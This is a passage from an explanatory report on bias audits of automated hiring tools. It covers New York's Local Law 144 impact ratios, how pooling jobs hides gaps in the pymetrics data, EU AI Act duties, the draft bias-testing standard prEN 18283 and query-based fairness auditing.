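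### Impact ratios in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers must ensure that an automated hiring or promotion tool has had a bias audit, and give the required notices, before they use it. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must post a summary on its website.

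The Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* set out the calculation. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. This is the disparate impact ratio, which the law calls simply the impact ratio. The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations such as Black women. These are some of the figures from the city's worked example:

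| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.98 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |

The auditor needs a record of the tool's decisions and each applicant's sex and race. No one has to explain, inspect or query the model, so the method works equally well for a deep network and a short list of rules. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what further evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

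US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no threshold, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met its duty to audit, although it may still be liable under other discrimination laws.

Some tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, a cutoff that may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. If 100 men and 100 women apply and half of each group scores above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, then 5% of the women and 15% of the men get interviews, a ratio of 0.33.

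One selection can also change a small group's ratio substantially. In the city's example, the only ratio below 0.8 is the 0.789 for Native American women, which is based on 17 applicants. If the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the summary gives a reason and the group's selection rate.

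### What employers published

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from only 18 employers and the required notices from only 13. The others did not necessarily break the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Of these audits, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8, so companies did publish some unfavorable results. The larger problem was that some figures may have been meaningless. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and some of that data consisted of scores from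 a random number generator.

Most audits (83%) lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x people are of unknown race, a group's true selection rate must lie between two limits:

selected / (applicants + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

In the city's example, the sex or race of 250 people is unknown. If all of them were Black, the impact ratio for Black applicants could be anywhere from 0.51 (if the tool rejected them all) to 1.27 (if it selected them all), instead of 0.84. These extremes are unlikely, but if only 38 of the 250 were Black, in line with their share of the other applicants, the ratio could still be as low as 0.77. Across the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption, and 28% under the proportional one.

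A published table can also contain mistakes that a reader cannot resolve. The city's example lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 204. In the breakdown by sex and race, Hispanic men and women add up to 395 applicants and 172 selections. The first pair gives a ratio of 0.97 and the second gives 0.84. With real data, an auditor could find the correct numbers in the underlying records, but the law does not require anyone to publish those records.

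The city has done little to check compliance. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the department to become more aggressive in its enforcement generally, under a new commissioner with more money and staff.

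### How pooling jobs hides a gap

Even a complete and honest audit can miss bias if it combines too many jobs. The city's example does this, since its figures come from a vendor that collected data from several employers. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. Pooling can hide a gap even when no job favours Black applicants, as these invented figures show:

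| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Warehouse | 280 of 400 (70%) | 560 of 800 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Both pooled | 780 of 1,400 (56%) | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 1.00 |

The tool treats Black and white applicants alike for warehouse jobs but treats Black applicants much worse for finance jobs. Yet Black applicants seem to do better than white applicants when the figures are pooled, because most of them applied for the job with the higher pass rate.

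*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the Stanford article, found something similar in real hiring. Its data cover about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. They come from pymetrics, a vendor that has job applicants play online games measuring traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the client's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database, and recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. The paper does not say whether these classifiers were deep networks.

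The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions. They included only positions with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race.

| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
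|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 4 of 877 | 0.8% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 | 25.9% |

Every pooled ratio is well above 0.8, but about a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to positions where the tool had an adverse impact on that group. (Stanford HAI gives 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but in the paper they are shares of applications. The shares of applicants are 31% and 19%.) The tool had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 8 of 48 computer and mathematical positions but only 2 of 64 sales positions. The average ratio was above 0.8 in both occupational groups, so grouping positions by occupation was not enough to reveal the adverse impact.

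The company had tried to remove bias from each model before using it, and outside researchers had confirmed that training for seven models included a limit on adverse impact. The gaps still appeared when real people applied, so an audit before deployment cannot replace one that uses actual decisions.

The study does not show that the gaps were unlawful. Bommasani and colleagues did not measure how well applicants would have done the job, and they could not tell whether the vendor could have built a less discriminatory model that served the employer equally well. About 60% of applicants had not stated their race. The data also end before New York's Local Law 144 took effect, so the results are not audits under that law. But an auditor who followed the city's example would have published the pooled ratios.

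They recommend measuring adverse impact for each position. This requires nothing extra where the data exist, but the ratio will be unreliable for positions with few applicants. They also found a harm that no audit of a single employer could detect. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, which is more than would be expected if the decisions were independent.

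### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit, education and welfare. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it (for example, a bank that buys a credit model).

| Article | Duty | Who gets the result |
|---|---|---|
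| 10 | The provider manages its data and examines them for bias | The provider, and authorities that ask |
| 11 | The provider writes technical documentation | Authorities and certification bodies |
| 13 | The provider makes the system clear enough to use properly | The deployer |
| 86 | The deployer explains a decision | The person affected |

Article 10 covers most of the choices that explanations of a model leave out. Providers must track where their data came from and how they labelled and cleaned them. They must also state what they assume the data measure. For the health-care algorithm, that would have meant stating that medical costs were used as a proxy for medical need. Providers must then look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to prevent and reduce them. These duties require a closer examination of a dataset than the EU's template for summarising training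 content, which lets developers of general-purpose models describe their filters in general terms.

Article 11 requires the provider to write the documentation before selling the system and to keep it up to date. The documentation must describe what the system is designed to optimise, the data it learned from and the measures used to test for discriminatory effects. It resembles a datasheet and a model card combined, except that the provider must complete it by law but doesn't have to publish it.

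Explainable AI matters most under Article 13, which requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. The Act does not specify a method. In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026), a team of lawyers and engineers worked through the duties for a system that predicts how long patients will stay in intensive care. They conclude that explanation methods can support transparency and human oversight but cannot meet all the Act's obligations, which also require risk management, legal assessment and technical standards. They also note that the Act mainly regulates providers and deployers, so it contains little about what end users such as doctors need.

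Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected job applicant could use the explanation to find a mistake in their record. But like a US credit refusal notice, the explanation covers only one decision.

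The duties in Articles 10, 11 and 13 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments known as the digital omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, so it will probably have little practical effect before the other duties apply.

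### A draft standard for testing bias

Article 10 does not specify how to test for bias or how much is too much. A European standard, prEN 18283, is meant to help settle this. It is still a draft, which opened for public comment in October 2026. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, summarises what it would require:

1. The provider identifies the groups at risk, starting from the list of protected characteristics in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. That list is much longer than New York's, which covers only sex, race and ethnicity.
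2. The provider chooses a fairness measure for each risk and justifies the choice.
3. The provider fixes the tolerated error before testing, so it cannot adjust the limit to fit the result.
4. The provider records all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation.

Providers would have to test the data and the system's output, but testing real-world outcomes would only be recommended. The Stanford study found its gaps in recommendations to real applicants, so the required tests' ability to catch such gaps would depend largely on whether providers test outputs on people who resemble those applicants.

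The provider can strongly influence whether a tool appears fair by choosing the measure. Napolitano imagines 100 candidates from each of two groups, with 50 qualified candidates in one and 20 in the other. A tool that finds 80% of the qualified people in each group recommends 40 and 16 of them, so it treats the groups equally by that measure. If it recommends nobody else, its impact ratio is 0.16/0.40, or 0.40, which would look very bad in a New York audit. Recommending 30 from each group would give a ratio of 1, but at least 10 of the 30 from the second group would be unqualified. According to the draft, a system cannot do best on every measure at once, and the provider should defend its choice.

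Napolitano's main objection is that hardly anyone would see that defence. The bias profile goes to authorities, not to applicants or researchers. Most providers of high-risk systems for hiring, credit, education and welfare can assess their own compliance without an outside auditor, and a provider can declare that its system is not high-risk. The documentation makes an audit possible, but nobody outside the company checks anything until an authority asks to see it.

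### Explanations as evidence of discrimination

A system must also comply with EU non-discrimination law, which is separate from the AI Act and older. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim.

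Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, ask whether post-hoc explanations could meet these legal definitions. They argue that the methods are often useful but cannot guarantee the insights they produce, so they cannot be the only safeguard of fairness in high-stakes decisions. They also argue that the law is inadequate for algorithmic decisions.

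The evidence since then supports their main conclusion. For direct discrimination, if the auditor can run a counterfactual test, it would be stronger evidence than a feature attribution of zero for sex. For indirect discrimination, the first step is to compare how a rule affects different groups, which an explanation of one person's refusal doesn't do. Explanations are more useful for the second step. If an attribution traces most of a gap between groups to unbroken employment, a court can ask whether the job requires it.

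Two cases about job advertisements on Facebook show that outcome figures can support a finding of discrimination without any explanation of the model. The campaign group Global Witness found that in France, Facebook showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and advertisements for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that the algorithm's delivery of job advertisements was discriminatory, and France's equality regulator agreed that October. Meta, which owns Facebook, replied that its algorithms try to reach the people most interested in an advertisement. That may well describe the model accurately, but it did not persuade the French regulator that the result was lawful.

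In EU discrimination cases, once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the defendant. A company would then have good reason to defend itself with an explanation of its model. That explanation can conceal bias, so a court or regulator needs some way to test it against the model's behaviour.

### Who needs access to what

The access an auditor needs depends on the question:

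| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| How large is the gap for this job? | Decisions and applicants' protected attributes, kept separately for each job |
| Does changing an attribute change the decision? | Permission to query the model |
| Which input or internal feature produces the gap? | The inputs and queries, and often the network's activations |
| Did the label, annotation or filter cause it? | Training data and documentation |
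| Would a less discriminatory model do the job? | The data, the provider's test results and the models it rejected |

Local Law 144 addresses only the first question, and its rules allow pooled data, which can distort the answer. The AI Act can help with all five, but mainly for authorities, who can demand the documentation, the training, validation and testing data, and in some circumstances the source code. Applicants get an explanation under Article 86, but it doesn't answer any of these questions about groups. The Act gives journalists and researchers no general right of access to high-risk systems.

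Protected attributes are often the hardest data to get, even for an auditor with full access to the model, because companies may not collect them and applicants may prefer not to state them. The AI Act allows providers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards, but this does not help if nobody has collected the data. An employer that wants to know whether its tool is fair therefore has to ask applicants about race or disability and convince them that their answers will not count against them.

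Permission to query a model can make up for some missing records. Bommasani and colleagues had the vendor pymetrics run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, including models for jobs they had never applied for. Each of the 939 people for whom they obtained results was recommended by at least 52 models. Records of past decisions could not have shown this. But the researchers depended on the vendor's cooperation, and they worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data. They suggest that legislators consider giving researchers a legal right of access, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms.

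Recent theory addresses how much an auditor can prove from queries. A statistical guarantee states that the estimated gap is within some margin of the true one with a chosen probability. By a cautious textbook bound (Hoeffding's inequality), an auditor who wants to measure a gap between two groups to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, needs about 3,500 random queries per group, whatever the model. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, try to use queries more efficiently by choosing each one in the light of earlier answers. They estimate the largest difference between any two groups' average outputs:

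μ = max over groups i, j of ( E[h(X) | group i] − E[h(X) | group j] )

Here h(X) is the model's output for a person X, and E is the average over the people in a group. The method does not need the model's weights. It also identifies which kinds of applicants face the largest gaps, which is a sort of explanation for groups rather than individuals. That would help with the pooling problem, because the results could include a warning about one part of the data even when the overall gap is near zero.

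Companies often resist such audits because someone could use the answers to copy the model. Ajarra and Basu ask only how the model compares members of different groups, and they prove that it is computationally hard in general to choose a limited set of such queries that would identify the model. They also extend their guarantees to cases where the owner falsifies some answers to hide a gap, as long as the chance of a false answer stays below one half.

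The guarantee still depends on which people the auditor asks about. The method draws its queries from a pool of realistic cases whose protected attributes the auditor knows, so it measures the gap only within that pool. If the pool contains mostly warehouse applicants, the auditor may get a precise, reliable figure that is of little use to someone applying for a job in finance.
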